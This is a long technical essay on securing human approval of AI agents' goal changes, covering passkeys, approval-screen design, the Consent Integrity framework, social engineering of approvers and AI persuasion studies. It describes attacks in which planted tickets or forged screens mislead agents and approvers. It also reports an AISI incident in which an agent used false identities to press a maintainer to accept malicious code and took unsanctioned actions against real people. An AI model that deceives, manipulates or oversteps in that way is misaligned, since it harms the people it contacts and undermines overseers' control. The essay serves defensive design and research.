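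NIST bars email from out-of-band authentication and no longer accepts push prompts that ask people to compare two codes and approve, because people may approve without comparing. It considers no out-of-band method resistant to phishing, since an impostor can pass on a code that the user types. A passkey is tied to the web address where the engineer registered it, so a lookalike approval page can't obtain a usable signature. Approval of an important goal change should use both a passkey and a separate channel, because they address different threats.

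Opinions differ on which keys are good enough. In TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, a product manager at Yubico argues that high-risk actions need a physical key and that synced passkeys may not be enough. Yubico sells such keys, but NIST's highest level of assurance also requires keys that can't leave their hardware. The argument is especially strong for agents, because a synced passkey might end up on the laptop where the agent runs.

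Neither choice of key proves what the engineer saw. Secure Payment Confirmation, a draft W3C specification that Gervais discusses, ties the signature more closely to what was displayed. The browser shows the payment details, and the receiving party checks that the signed details match the transaction it expects. The draft covers only payments, but a comparable method for goal changes would have the phone's operating system display the record before signing it.

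### The Human Approval and Presence Specification and Oracle's plans

iProov, a biometrics company, published the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS) on 17 September 2026. It is one company's experimental proposal and not an established standard. The release includes test material and a partial reference implementation under an open-source licence. Biometric Update's *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* describes it as a way to tie a provider's statement that a person was present and approved to one machine-readable action. HAPS doesn't prescribe how to prove presence, so a provider need not use biometrics.

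The first hosted service followed on 22 October. According to iProov, a policy engine from Cerbos holds the agent's action, and the service shows it to a named approver. If the approver accepts and passes a face check, iProov issues a signed, single-use credential for that exact action.

iProov's service combines a check on the person with a record of what they approved, which a face scan alone can't do. iProov claims that no agent could produce such proof by itself, but its announcements include no test results. The receiving system also has to trust iProov, because the credential is iProov's statement about the approver, whereas a passkey signature comes from the approver's own key. The service covers actions, so to use it for a goal change, an operator would have to make installing one exact goal record the action that needs approval.

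Proof, another identity company, uses a hardware-protected key to sign evidence linking a verified person to the approved terms, and the receiving service can check that evidence independently. But according to Biometric Update, the agent presents the requested action to the user, so the display is separate from the agent only if the signing software also shows the terms.

Oracle's biometric check for agent operations is at an earlier stage. Tsipursky reports that Oracle's plans of 28 October 2026 would let organisations require an authorised employee to pass the check before an agent performs a sensitive operation. His account doesn't establish that the check would be tied to the exact operation. According to its product announcement, Oracle already has a face check that employers can use before an employee performs a high-risk action. Oracle says the product can also prompt employees at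 random after they log in, for instance every 7 to 14 days. A periodic prompt can confirm who is using an account, but it gives no evidence about any particular decision.

### Misleading accounts, compromised phones and delay

Isolating the channel doesn't prevent the agent from sending a false explanation through it. If the agent falsely claims that customers can't pay, the phone may display the claim in full and the engineer may accept the goal because of it. The enforcement layer should omit the agent's account or show it visibly apart from the record, and should take facts such as the current payment failure rate from the monitoring system. This doesn't help an approver who reads only the agent's account, as Kodathala and colleagues found with their simulated approvers.

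Moving the approval to a phone also makes the phone a target. Malicious software on it could show the engineer one change and have the key sign another, and every later check would succeed. For the most serious changes, the engineer can compare the record on a second, independent device, or the operator can require approval from a second person with their own phone. NIST requires providers to disable a lost or compromised device as soon as its owner reports it. Kodathala and colleagues didn't test a compromised display on the agent's machine, the situation in which a separate phone should help most, so it isn't clear how much the phone adds in practice.

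Delay is the most likely of these problems in everyday use. While the engineer is in a meeting, the agent can continue its diagnosis and prepare the repair in the test environment. A standing grant can also let it undo an earlier redirection. An on-call approver covers the engineer's absence, and a second registered key covers a lost phone, without lowering the standard of evidence.

If the approval service fails, the agent can't get a new goal, but the engineer can still redirect the traffic by hand from her own account. Operators should keep that manual route working and test it. They shouldn't let requests go through automatically while the service is down, because anyone able to interrupt the service could then change the agent's goal.

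## What the approver should see

A separate phone stops the agent from answering for the engineer, but she still has to rely on what the phone displays. Designers of digital signatures faced the same problem, because a signature covers the exact contents of a file, but the signer sees only a picture of the file on a screen, and the two can differ. Their principle, "what you see is what you sign," requires the display to match the content that the signature covers. Hardware wallets, small devices for approving cryptocurrency payments, follow this principle by sending the payment details from a protected chip straight to the device's own screen, bypassing software that an attacker could alter.

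Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, adapts the principle to coding agents and calls the result Consent Integrity. This is harder to achieve with agents than with payments because the agent usually writes the description that the person reads, so anyone who controls the agent can forge it. The action may also be a low-level command that means little to a person until a program decodes it, whereas a payment consists of an amount and a payee, which a person can read directly.

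### The four conditions of Consent Integrity

Weng's design puts a mediator between the agent and the computer. Like the enforcement layer, it is a program outside the agent that every consequential action has to pass through. Consent Integrity holds if each of these actions meets four conditions:

1. Truthful rendering: the mediator computes what the person sees from the action itself, never from the agent's description.
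2. Faithfulness: the display includes every fact about the action that matters for security, even if the command disguises it. Examples are the network addresses it contacts, whether it runs downloaded code or reads passwords, and whether it destroys data for good.
3. Trusted path: the display and the person's answer travel over a channel that the agent can't draw on, cover up or answer.
4. Binding to execution: no other action can run under that approval.

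The out-of-band channel provides the trusted path, and the signed digest provides the binding. The remaining requirement is a display that renders the action truthfully and includes the part that matters. A display generated from the real action can still leave that part out.

In Weng's example, the agent describes a command as applying recommended editor settings, but the mediator decodes the command and shows that it will download code from the internet and run it. In one similar attack that Kodathala and colleagues showed to language-model approvers, the user had asked for a report to go to their boss, and the agent had quietly added an outside recipient. All 15 models approved when they saw only the agent's description, and all 15 refused when they saw a card generated from the actual call.

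### Marking what the software cannot explain

No program can work out everything that any command might do. A compiled program, for instance, may reveal little about its behaviour until it runs. Weng therefore defines an achievable version of faithfulness relative to the analyser, the part of the mediator that decodes actions. Let F(A) be all the facts about action A that matter for security, D(A) the ones the analyser can reliably extract, and R(A) what the person sees. Full faithfulness requires

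F(A) ⊆ R(A)

while the achievable version requires only

D(A) ⊆ R(A)

together with a rule for everything else. If the analyser can't classify an action, the display must mark it as uninspectable or high-risk. The software may admit that it can't explain an action, but it must never present a dangerous one as safe. Weng's target is that no dangerous action runs without either an explanation or such a mark.

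Weng tested a prototype on two public collections compiled by others. One lists ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, and Weng turned its entries into 1,330 commands. The other contains 28,798 examples of normal use.

| What the prototype did | Abuses of ordinary tools | Normal commands |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted the user and named a danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompted the user and marked the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
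| Let the command through silently | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype flagged 90% of the abuses, but it could name a danger in only about a third of the ones it flagged. It marked normal commands uninspectable more often than it marked abuses that way, so on these figures an approver has no reason to suspect a command just because it is marked uninspectable.

Of the 133 abuses that passed silently, 85 wrote to temporary folders that the analyser doesn't treat as off-limits. Another 19 wrote files that would do harm only when a later step used them, and eight were harmless basic actions such as creating a folder. Weng counts the remaining 21 as genuine misses.

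All 133 ran through programs on the analyser's trust list, the tools that may run without a prompt. A shorter list would catch more abuses, but even more normal commands would need approval, and people would soon stop reading the prompts. Better analysis helps somewhat. When Weng extended the analyser to recognise more kinds of sensitive reads and writes, silent passes fell from 15.0% to 10.0%. But a mediator that only inspects commands before they run can't entirely avoid the trade-off between catching abuses and interrupting people.

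The 87.0% probably overstates the burden in daily work. The collection covers 6,503 tools, averaging four or five examples each, so an obscure tool counts as much as one that developers use every hour.

Weng's prototype includes the analyser, the display text and the binding to execution, but not the other two parts of the design. Weng assumes that the agent can't bypass the mediator or interfere with the display or the answer. The tests involved no live agents or human approvers.

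In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built more of the design, for agents that operate a web browser. Their software reads the destination, recipient and amount from the form the browser is about to submit. It shows them in the browser's own frame, where a web page can't draw, and checks the action again just before submitting it. Refusal is the default. On a benchmark of 24 scenarios, between 68% and 100% of attacks succeeded without the card, depending on the model, and none succeeded with it. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks, and the card never wrongly blocked one. A program made the approval decisions in place of a person, so the results don't show whether a person would have read the card properly.

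### What belongs on the screen for a goal change

A goal record is easier to display than a command because its parts already have names and meanings. The trade-off over the trust list also matters less here, since every goal change that reaches this stage goes to a person anyway. The enforcement layer can compute two of the most important items by comparing the old record with the new one:

constraints removed = C_old \ C_new

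effects newly possible = E_new \ E_old

C is the set of constraints, E is the set of permitted effects, and the backslash means "items in the first set that are not in the second".

The screen should show the old and new goals side by side, so that the approver doesn't have to rely on a memory of the old goal that may be hours old. It should quote the old goal exactly, as Hossain and colleagues do with the user's original restriction, so that a paraphrase doesn't weaken it.

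If the agent has reworded a constraint, the screen should show one constraint removed and another added, unless the layer can prove that the new one is at least as strict. In the payments example, the agent replaces the ban on changing production with a rule that a colleague must review the repair first. Calling this an "updated" constraint would hide from the approver that the ban was removed.

The approver should see the target and quantity of each new effect, as well as its type. Zhu and Wang describe a recovery step that uses a permitted tool but widens its reach from one account to every account, a change that a list of tools would not show. The approver also needs a statement of what a command will do, because the raw command is not enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports, 31 of which illustrate this.

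The finishing condition needs its own row because the agent can make it easier without asking for any new permission.

The layer can use its records to show who proposed the change, whether the engineer had asked for it, and what outside material the agent had read beforehand. Irshad and colleagues' card similarly shows whether the details of an action came from the user's instruction or from a web page. The screen shouldn't name a cause, though, because the records can't establish why the agent made the proposal.

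Reversibility has to cover an effect's results as well as the effect itself. An operator can move traffic back within minutes, but that doesn't refund a customer whom the faulty version charged twice. The layer can't determine from an effect's name whether it is reversible, so someone has to record in advance what can be undone and how.

The approver should see both when the request lapses and when the new goal would end. An approver who sees only "expires 10:35" may think the agent loses its new permissions at 10:35.

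The screen should also explain what happens if she refuses. Otherwise, she may assume that refusing stops the diagnosis or leaves customers with no way to pay.

The agent's own argument comes last, labeled as unverified. It is worth keeping because it may contain a reason that the record has no field for. Kodathala and colleagues keep it collapsed until the user opens it, which is a sensible default.

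Their other rules for the card work well for goal changes. Two different requests must never produce the same display. The software makes invisible characters visible and shortens long values only with a clear marker and a way to see the rest. Names the agent chose stay in their own section so that approvers don't mistake them for the system's labels. The title lists every recipient or account, and the card flags any command that contains code to run.

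### The payments request on two screens

At 10:22 the agent proposes the amended goal. A poor screen might show the engineer this:

> Restore payments once a colleague has reviewed the repair. Approve?

The sentence is accurate and even mentions the review. A full screen for the same request would open with this statement: "If you approve, the agent may send all customers to the repaired version once a colleague has recorded a review. Nobody has recorded one yet." It would then show the two goals.

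| | Goal now, since 09:00 | Goal if you approve |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Find out why the deployment failed in the test environment | Restore payments |
| Constraints | Change nothing in production | REMOVED: change nothing in production. ADDED: a colleague reviews the repair before production traffic moves |
| Permitted effects | Write a report | Write a report. NEW: redirect all production traffic to the repaired version, once |
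| Finished when | The report is delivered | A test payment goes through; no report required |
| Ends at the latest | No time limit | 12:00, when the 09:00 goal returns |

The rest of the screen would give her what she needs to weigh the change.

| Item | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|
| Origin | Proposed by the diagnosis agent at 10:22. No message from you asks for this change. The agent read a customer's support ticket at 10:14. |
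| Current state | 41% of payments have failed in the last ten minutes (monitoring system) |
| Can it be undone? | Traffic can return to the previous version in about two minutes. Payments taken in the meantime can't be undone automatically. |
| Could not be checked | Whether the repaired version works with live customer data |
| Time to answer | Until 10:35 |
| If you refuse | The agent continues the diagnosis and delivers its report. Production stays as it is, and you can still redirect traffic yourself. |
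| Agent's explanation, unverified | Closed; tap to open |

The one-line summary omits the production traffic and the lifted ban. It also doesn't mention that the agent no longer has to deliver the report, which is easier to miss. A list of new permissions wouldn't show this, because the change only removes a duty and the agent is still allowed to write the report. The engineer may well accept the change, since working payments matter more this morning, but she should know that she is giving up the report.

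The row for what the software could not check applies Weng's rule about uninspectable actions. The layer can identify the repaired version by its digest and confirm that the version hasn't changed, but it can't check whether the code is good.

### A study of consequence-oriented approval

Hossain and colleagues tested a display built on similar ideas. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each person one of four interfaces. Everyone made 12 decisions, six about requests that broke the user's restriction and six about legitimate ones. The requests concerned email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some came at the end of a 12-step task.

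The conventional prompt briefly described the next action. A second interface showed the exact details of the call. The chronological log added the user's original restriction and every earlier event. The last interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the action's consequence. For the supplier invoices, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would disclose those rows to the auditor. It linked this statement to the events that supported it, and the participant had to judge whether the user had allowed that disclosure.

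| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Comparing the ledger with the log isolates the effect of arranging those facts better, and the evidence for that effect is weaker. After adjustment for the type and length of task and the order of the requests, people using the ledger approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people using the log. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true difference under the statistical model, runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The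 ledger probably helped, but the study can't rule out that it made no difference.

The same uncertainty applies to comprehension, which was 5.1 points higher (interval −4.1 to 14.8), and to approvals of legitimate requests, which were 1.7 points lower (−10.9 to 7.5). The clearest difference was that people using the ledger decided about five seconds faster than those using the log (0.1 to 11 seconds). Both groups found the work about equally demanding, and much more demanding than people with the conventional prompt did. People using the ledger were also slightly better at judging their own accuracy.

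Refusing legitimate requests would matter more in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are rare. If only ten of every 1,000 requests were unsafe and people approved at the same rates as in the study, they would approve about three unsafe requests and refuse 124 legitimate ones with the log. With the ledger, they would approve two or three unsafe requests and refuse 140 legitimate ones. This is only a rough illustration, because real approvers would probably behave differently when almost every request is legitimate.

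People did no better at catching violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved seven of 30 of these unsafe requests with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation instead. A goal change could present the same problem. For example, the repaired version might contain a package that the agent downloaded after reading the support ticket, and a screen that names only the version would not show this.

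The study tested approval of actions, not goal changes. Its results therefore have the same limit as those of Kodathala and colleagues, which is that quoting the old restriction doesn't settle whether the engineer should lift it. The researchers also didn't register their analysis in advance.

### How much to show

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) point out that people often grant too much permission when prompts overwhelm them. None of the 21 proposed permission systems they surveyed combined low user effort, formally defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't rely on AI. The five commercial agents they tried tended either to ask for approval very often or to leave the decision to an automated reviewer that users could barely inspect or control.

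Showing the approver less also carries risk. Kodathala and colleagues tested a card that showed only the payee and the amount. With a simulated approver who reads the main fields, 20% of attacks succeeded with this card, compared with 6% with the full card. The difference came from details the shorter card left out, such as an email's text or an extra recipient.

A workable rule is that the screen can collapse unchanged text but must show every change. If only one sentence in a long field changes, the screen should open at that sentence. Most goal records will then fit on a phone without much scrolling, because an edit rarely changes every field. The payments request is an exception because it changes everything, and such a request should look long.

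The acceptable length also depends on how often people see the screen. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took about half a minute per decision with the fuller displays, twice as long as with the conventional prompt. That delay is acceptable for one or two goal changes in a morning but would be unworkable for every command an agent runs. If the engineer receives a full screen several times an hour, the operator should revise the rules that decide which changes reach her and leave the screen as it is.

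### Who writes the summary

People are most likely to read the statement at the top of the screen, so the agent shouldn't write it. The simplest alternative is a fixed template that the enforcement layer fills in from the record, such as "If you approve, the agent may [effect] [number of times] after [condition]." Templates are predictable, and the operator can test them in advance. But they cover only consequences that someone anticipated, and their wording may be clumsy.

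A monitor that tracks earlier events can show the approver more, as the ledger does, but the approver then relies on the monitor's record being complete. Participants in the study always saw correct statements, whereas in practice an approver won't see a violation that the monitor misses. In separate tests without participants, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 86.2% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, and 63.8% when part of the event record was missing.

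A language model could write a more natural summary. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that models should help people express and confirm what they want but shouldn't make the decision. One reason is that someone who can manipulate the agent's model may also be able to manipulate a second model that checks it. The paper considers models better suited to narrow, structured material than to judging arbitrary text.

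A model that summarizes the change for the approver should receive only the two goal records and the computed differences, not the support ticket, the chat or the agent's explanation. The agent could still influence the summary, because it proposed the new record and may have written some of its free text. Fields with a fixed vocabulary, such as a system identifier or a number of uses, give it less room to do so.

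The coverage and faithfulness requirements for translating a policy into formal rules can also apply to summarizing a formal record in plain language. Every changed field must appear in the summary, and every sentence of the summary must link to a field. Software can check that these links exist, but not that the sentence and the field mean the same thing. The full record should therefore stay visible below the summary, and the engineer's signature should cover the record.

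None of these studies tested what happens when the summary is wrong. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but mistaken summary could encourage the overreliance the design aims to prevent. They recommend a study in which some summaries are deliberately false or incomplete.

### Misreading an accurate screen

Consent Integrity covers what the screen shows but not whether the person understands it. People using the ledger could see all the relevant facts, yet they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and got 18.3% of the comprehension questions wrong. The language models that Kodathala and colleagues tested did worst on attacks that replaced a visible value with a plausible one. When they saw the actual call, they refused 88% of those attacks and all of the attacks that the agent's description had concealed. Someone who doesn't know the right account number can't recognize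 a wrong one by looking at it.

The engineer could misread several lines of the payments screen even though each is correct. She may take "A test payment goes through" to mean that customers can pay again, but the test might use a company card while other payment methods still fail. She could read "Redirect all production traffic once" as a brief trial, when it moves every customer to the new version and leaves them there. She may also conclude that the whole change is low-risk because traffic can return in two minutes.

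More precise wording helps with such lines. The finishing condition could name the payment methods that the test covers, and the redirection could state how many customers it affects and for how long. Operators can find the lines that need this by showing the screen to the people who will use it and asking them what the agent could do after approval. They should then rewrite the lines that people misunderstand.

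The engineer also needs a way to ask a question before she decides. A button could send the record to a colleague who knows the router, and the 09:00 goal would stay in force in the meantime. If she asks the agent instead, its reply should appear with the rest of its unverified explanation.

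## How approvers are deceived and persuaded

The engineer can misread an accurate screen on her own, but someone may also want her to misread it. Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person into granting something. Digests and signatures offer little protection against it, because they can't show whether her reasons for approving a change were true.

### Who is deceiving the approver

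| Who deceives | What the engineer wrongly believes | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider, through text the agent reads | The change came out of the agent's work on her task | A screen showing where the proposal came from and what the agent had read |
| An outsider who contacts her directly | Someone with authority wants the change | Asking that person, using contact details from the company's own directory |
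| The agent | Its account is accurate and complete | Facts from the monitoring system, and a colleague's opinion |

An outsider can influence the engineer through the support ticket without contacting her. The ticket leads the agent to propose moving production traffic, and the agent may recommend this sincerely. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) uses the term "synthetic social engineering" for misleading material meant to redirect an agent from its authorised objectives, and focuses on cases where another agent sends it. In the paper's example, an organisation lets its agent draft an event brief but requires separate approval to publish it. If an outside service offers to check the facts, the agent can accept as long as it still treats publication as a separate decision.

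An impostor can phone the engineer, claim to be the head of payments, and say that a request is on its way and has to go through. Every line of that request may be accurate, so the impostor doesn't have to change anything on her screen. MSMT, a team through which 11 governments monitor sanctions on North Korea, reported in October 2025 that North Korean thieves had posed as recruiters, investors and, in one case, a former contractor whom the target trusted. In another case, they took over a chief executive's email account and wrote to more than 250 people from it, so anyone who replied to check that a message was real would have reached the thieves.

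The agent may also argue for the change, either because it is mistaken or because it is pursuing something the engineer doesn't want. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, point out that research on controlling AI usually treats human oversight as scarce but reliable, and rarely as a target. They divide persuasion into three steps: the person discusses the question with the AI, the AI tries to persuade them, and the attempt succeeds. An approval screen that leaves little room for the agent's argument limits the first step. Levy and colleagues add that a weak argument can make the person more suspicious.

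These routes can combine. If a planted ticket misleads the agent and the agent's sincere argument then misleads the engineer, she needs both to know where the proposal came from and to have an independent source of facts.

### Recognising a misleading request

An outsider or the agent can make the same few kinds of misleading request. In the payments example, these requests might look like this.

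| Form | What the engineer hears or reads | What she should check |
|---|---|---|
| A widening presented as a clarification | "I'm only making the goal clearer: get payments working" | Has the list of permitted effects grown, or has a constraint gone? |
| False urgency | "This has to happen before 10:30" | Does anyone other than the requester know of this deadline? |
| Borrowed authority | "The head of payments has already agreed" | Does that person confirm it? |
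| A series of small steps | "Could I also restart one production service?" | How far has the goal moved since 09:00? |
| A true but incomplete account | "Traffic can go back in two minutes" | What can't go back, such as a double charge? |

Urgency is hard to judge because the emergency may be real. If the monitoring system shows that 41% of payments are failing, the engineer needs to act quickly. But she can redirect the traffic herself, and the agent's proposal may not be the right response. The request's expiry time adds pressure too, because "Until 10:35" can look like a deadline for the repair. The screen should say that she can let the request expire and ask for a new one with current facts.

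An approver who sees only the current goal and the proposed one can miss how much a series of small changes adds up to. Suppose the agent asks at 10:05 to read production logs, at 10:15 to restart one production service, at 10:30 to send 1% of customers to the repaired version, and at 10:45 to send the rest. Each screen shows one modest addition to a goal the engineer has already accepted. By 10:45 the agent controls all production traffic, although she began by forbidding any change to production. The enforcement layer keeps the 09:00 record, so it can also show the total difference from that record and how many changes she has accepted since. The attacks that Kodathala and colleagues consider include splitting one effect into smaller pieces.

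An incomplete account is the hardest kind of misleading account to object to because it contains no false statements. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt asking for approval to run a setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A trusted rendering can expose such omissions as long as the display is genuine. Kodathala and colleagues, and other security researchers, have forged approval dialogs in tests.

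### Several approvers and one false screen

Operators often add a second approver for serious changes. This helps much less if one false screen can mislead both people.

Bybit, a Dubai-based cryptocurrency exchange, kept funds in a wallet that needed signatures from several authorised people. Thieves took about $1.5 billion from it on or about 21 February 2025, and the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. According to MSMT, the thieves had altered the web interface of the company that supplied the wallet software. The signers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the request they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. Kitco News' *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025) quotes Bybit's cofounder Ben Zhou, who wrote on the day of the theft that all the signers had seen the correct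 address.

A theft of about $230 million from the Indian exchange WazirX in July 2024 may have worked in a similar way. The exchange's wallet required four signatures, three from WazirX and one from the company that held its keys. MSMT reports that investigators found no evidence of tampering with the three WazirX signers' devices. Security researchers suspect that someone altered the requests, so that the signers authorised a change to the wallet's code instead of a transfer.

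If three approvers each miss a bad request one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. Their mistakes are not independent if they all read the same false screen, because a convincing one will probably mislead all of them. The signatures at Bybit also gave no protection, because they matched the harmful request.

For the payments team, giving a second engineer her own phone isn't enough if both phones receive their text from the same server. One phone should generate its display from the record it is about to sign, using separately maintained software. A difference between the two screens would reveal a problem before either engineer signs.

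### Prompts repeated until someone accepts

Attackers can also wear an approver down without saying anything false. Many companies confirm a password login by sending a prompt to the employee's phone, a form of multifactor authentication (MFA). Someone who has stolen the password can trigger hundreds of prompts in a short time, a technique known as push bombing or MFA fatigue. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), says that people may approve a prompt by accident, to make the prompts stop, or because they assume one of them is legitimate.

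Even a careful person is vulnerable to enough prompts. If the chance of accepting any one of them is p, and each decision is independent, the chance of accepting at least one of n prompts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each prompt has a 1% chance of being approved, the chance of getting at least one approval is 3% after three prompts, 63% after 100, and 95% after 300. Annoyance would probably make the approver more likely to approve each prompt as they continue.

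CISA describes a remedy called number matching, in which the login screen shows a number and the employee has to type it into the app on her phone. If a stranger started the login, the number is on the stranger's screen, so she can't accept the prompt by mistake, and the stranger gains nothing by sending more. CISA regards this as an interim measure for organisations that can't yet adopt phishing-resistant methods such as passkeys. CISA's *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* rates ordinary prompts as vulnerable to push bombing and user error. According to SecurityWeek's summary of the agency's ratings, number matching protects against push bombing but remains vulnerable to phishing. The number-matching fact sheet gives no figures for how well the method works.

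Number matching doesn't transfer directly to goal changes. An employee normally starts her own login, so a number on her screen distinguishes her request from a stranger's. The agent starts every proposal for a goal change, and if it also displayed the number, it could show her one each time. The number should therefore appear beside the full record of the proposal, in a console that she opens herself and that the agent can't access. Typing the number would show that she had opened the record, but not that she had read it.

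Agent products seem poorly prepared for repeated approval requests. Kodathala and colleagues could measure how seven runtimes handled a flood of such requests within a run, and none limited it.

### How persuasive AI systems are

Early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, and those tested against professional debaters did worse. Those results are weak evidence about current models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with more recent models, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

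In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI persuader, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants which kind of persuader they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The skilled human groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the topics and had weeks to prepare.

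| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, compared with the neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues invited 43 of the debaters back, let them practise against the AI and showed them what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. After this training, the AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to about 55 words per message, down from 294, and made it wait about a minute and a half before replying.

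The probable reason is the amount of material the AI can produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and 12 when restricted, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also had little sense of when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

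In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised average donations by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised them by 6.6 pence. Neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later. The AI's effect on political attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 points after five to ten months.

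These results can't be converted into a rate of wrong approvals. A shift of 13 points on an opinion scale would change a yes-or-no decision only for someone who was already close to deciding the other way. The participants were discussing public policy with a stranger, whereas the engineer knows her systems and can look up the payment failure rate. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade, which an operator wouldn't normally do.

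Other differences make approval riskier. An approval takes effect at once, so it doesn't help if the agent's argument no longer persuades the engineer a month later. She may also have to decide within minutes. Telling her that an AI wrote the argument may not protect her, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. An "unverified" label on the agent's explanation may therefore protect her less than hiding the explanation until she asks for it.

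The experiment with the restricted AI also suggests limiting the agent to a few sentences of explanation and not letting it argue back at length. This would probably reduce the risk but not remove it, because the restricted AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters. None of the participants was approving anything for an agent, so both suggestions need testing with real approvers.

Researchers who study the danger disagree about where it is greatest. Levy and colleagues asked eight of them to assess five scenarios in AI companies, such as an AI persuading an engineer to accept vulnerable code or a security analyst to suppress important alerts. The median respondent rated four of the scenarios "realistic" or "very realistic". But when respondents ranked the scenarios by risk, four of the five received every rank from most to least risky. Those who gave low estimates stressed how hard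 it is for an AI to evade monitoring and keep up its persuasion for a long time, while those who gave high estimates tended to assume that it had already done so. With so few respondents, the survey is useful mainly for showing what they disagree about.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an agent tried to influence an approver without being instructed to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that one agent used false identities to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code, and that the maintainer refused.

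AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI has found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

The test conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe the challenge couldn't be solved within the permitted scope, although the agent behaved similarly in runs with correct instructions. AISI isn't certain to what extent the agent thought it was dealing with real people. The incident therefore shows that a current model can do this, but not how often one would in ordinary use. According to Levy and colleagues, AISI has since built a test with simulated internet access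 and found a similar tendency in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The maintainer was in much the same position as an approver of goal changes, with the added difficulty that anyone can open an account and comment on an open-source project. A company can keep invented colleagues from approving a change, because the enforcement layer accepts only answers signed with a registered approver's key. But the agent could still mention invented supporters in its explanation, and the engineer would have to check whether they exist.

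Careful people prevented the worst outcome. One was the maintainer, and another was a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment. AISI warns that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented a worse outcome, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

### Checking, waiting and refusing

Approvers can protect themselves by checking a request with the person who supposedly wants it, waiting before they decide, limiting repeated requests, and refusing when in doubt. Kodathala and colleagues measured the effect of limiting repeated requests, using simulated approvers. None of the experiments described above measured the effects of the other three precautions.

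If someone says that the head of payments wants the traffic moved, the engineer should call the head of payments on a number from the company directory. Asking "What do you want done about payments?" is better than asking "Did you approve this?", because a busy person may say yes to the second question without knowing which request it refers to.

Confirmation is worthless if it comes from the wrong person. Kodathala and colleagues describe two examples from a two-week study in which testers tried to mislead agents. In one, two agents rightly distrusted an email, but then messaged the owner's chat account to check that the owner controlled it, although that account might also have been compromised. In the other, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both answers came from the person who had requested the reset, not from the owner. These examples involve agents,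 but a person could make the same mistake by replying to a suspicious message to verify it.

A phone call would not have prevented every deception. If Bybit's signers had called one another, each could honestly have confirmed a routine transfer. A call can establish who wants a change, but someone still has to compare the request with the record.

A cooling-off period gives the engineer time to call someone, read the log or have a colleague test the repaired version. It is less clear that a delay weakens the effect of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after months, so we can't tell from their results what happens in ten minutes or overnight.

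The facts behind a decision can also go out of date during a delay, so the delay should come before the engineer signs, and the enforcement layer should read the facts again when the delay ends. A delay suits changes that are hard to undo and can wait, such as permission to delete old payment records, but not an urgent repair during an outage.

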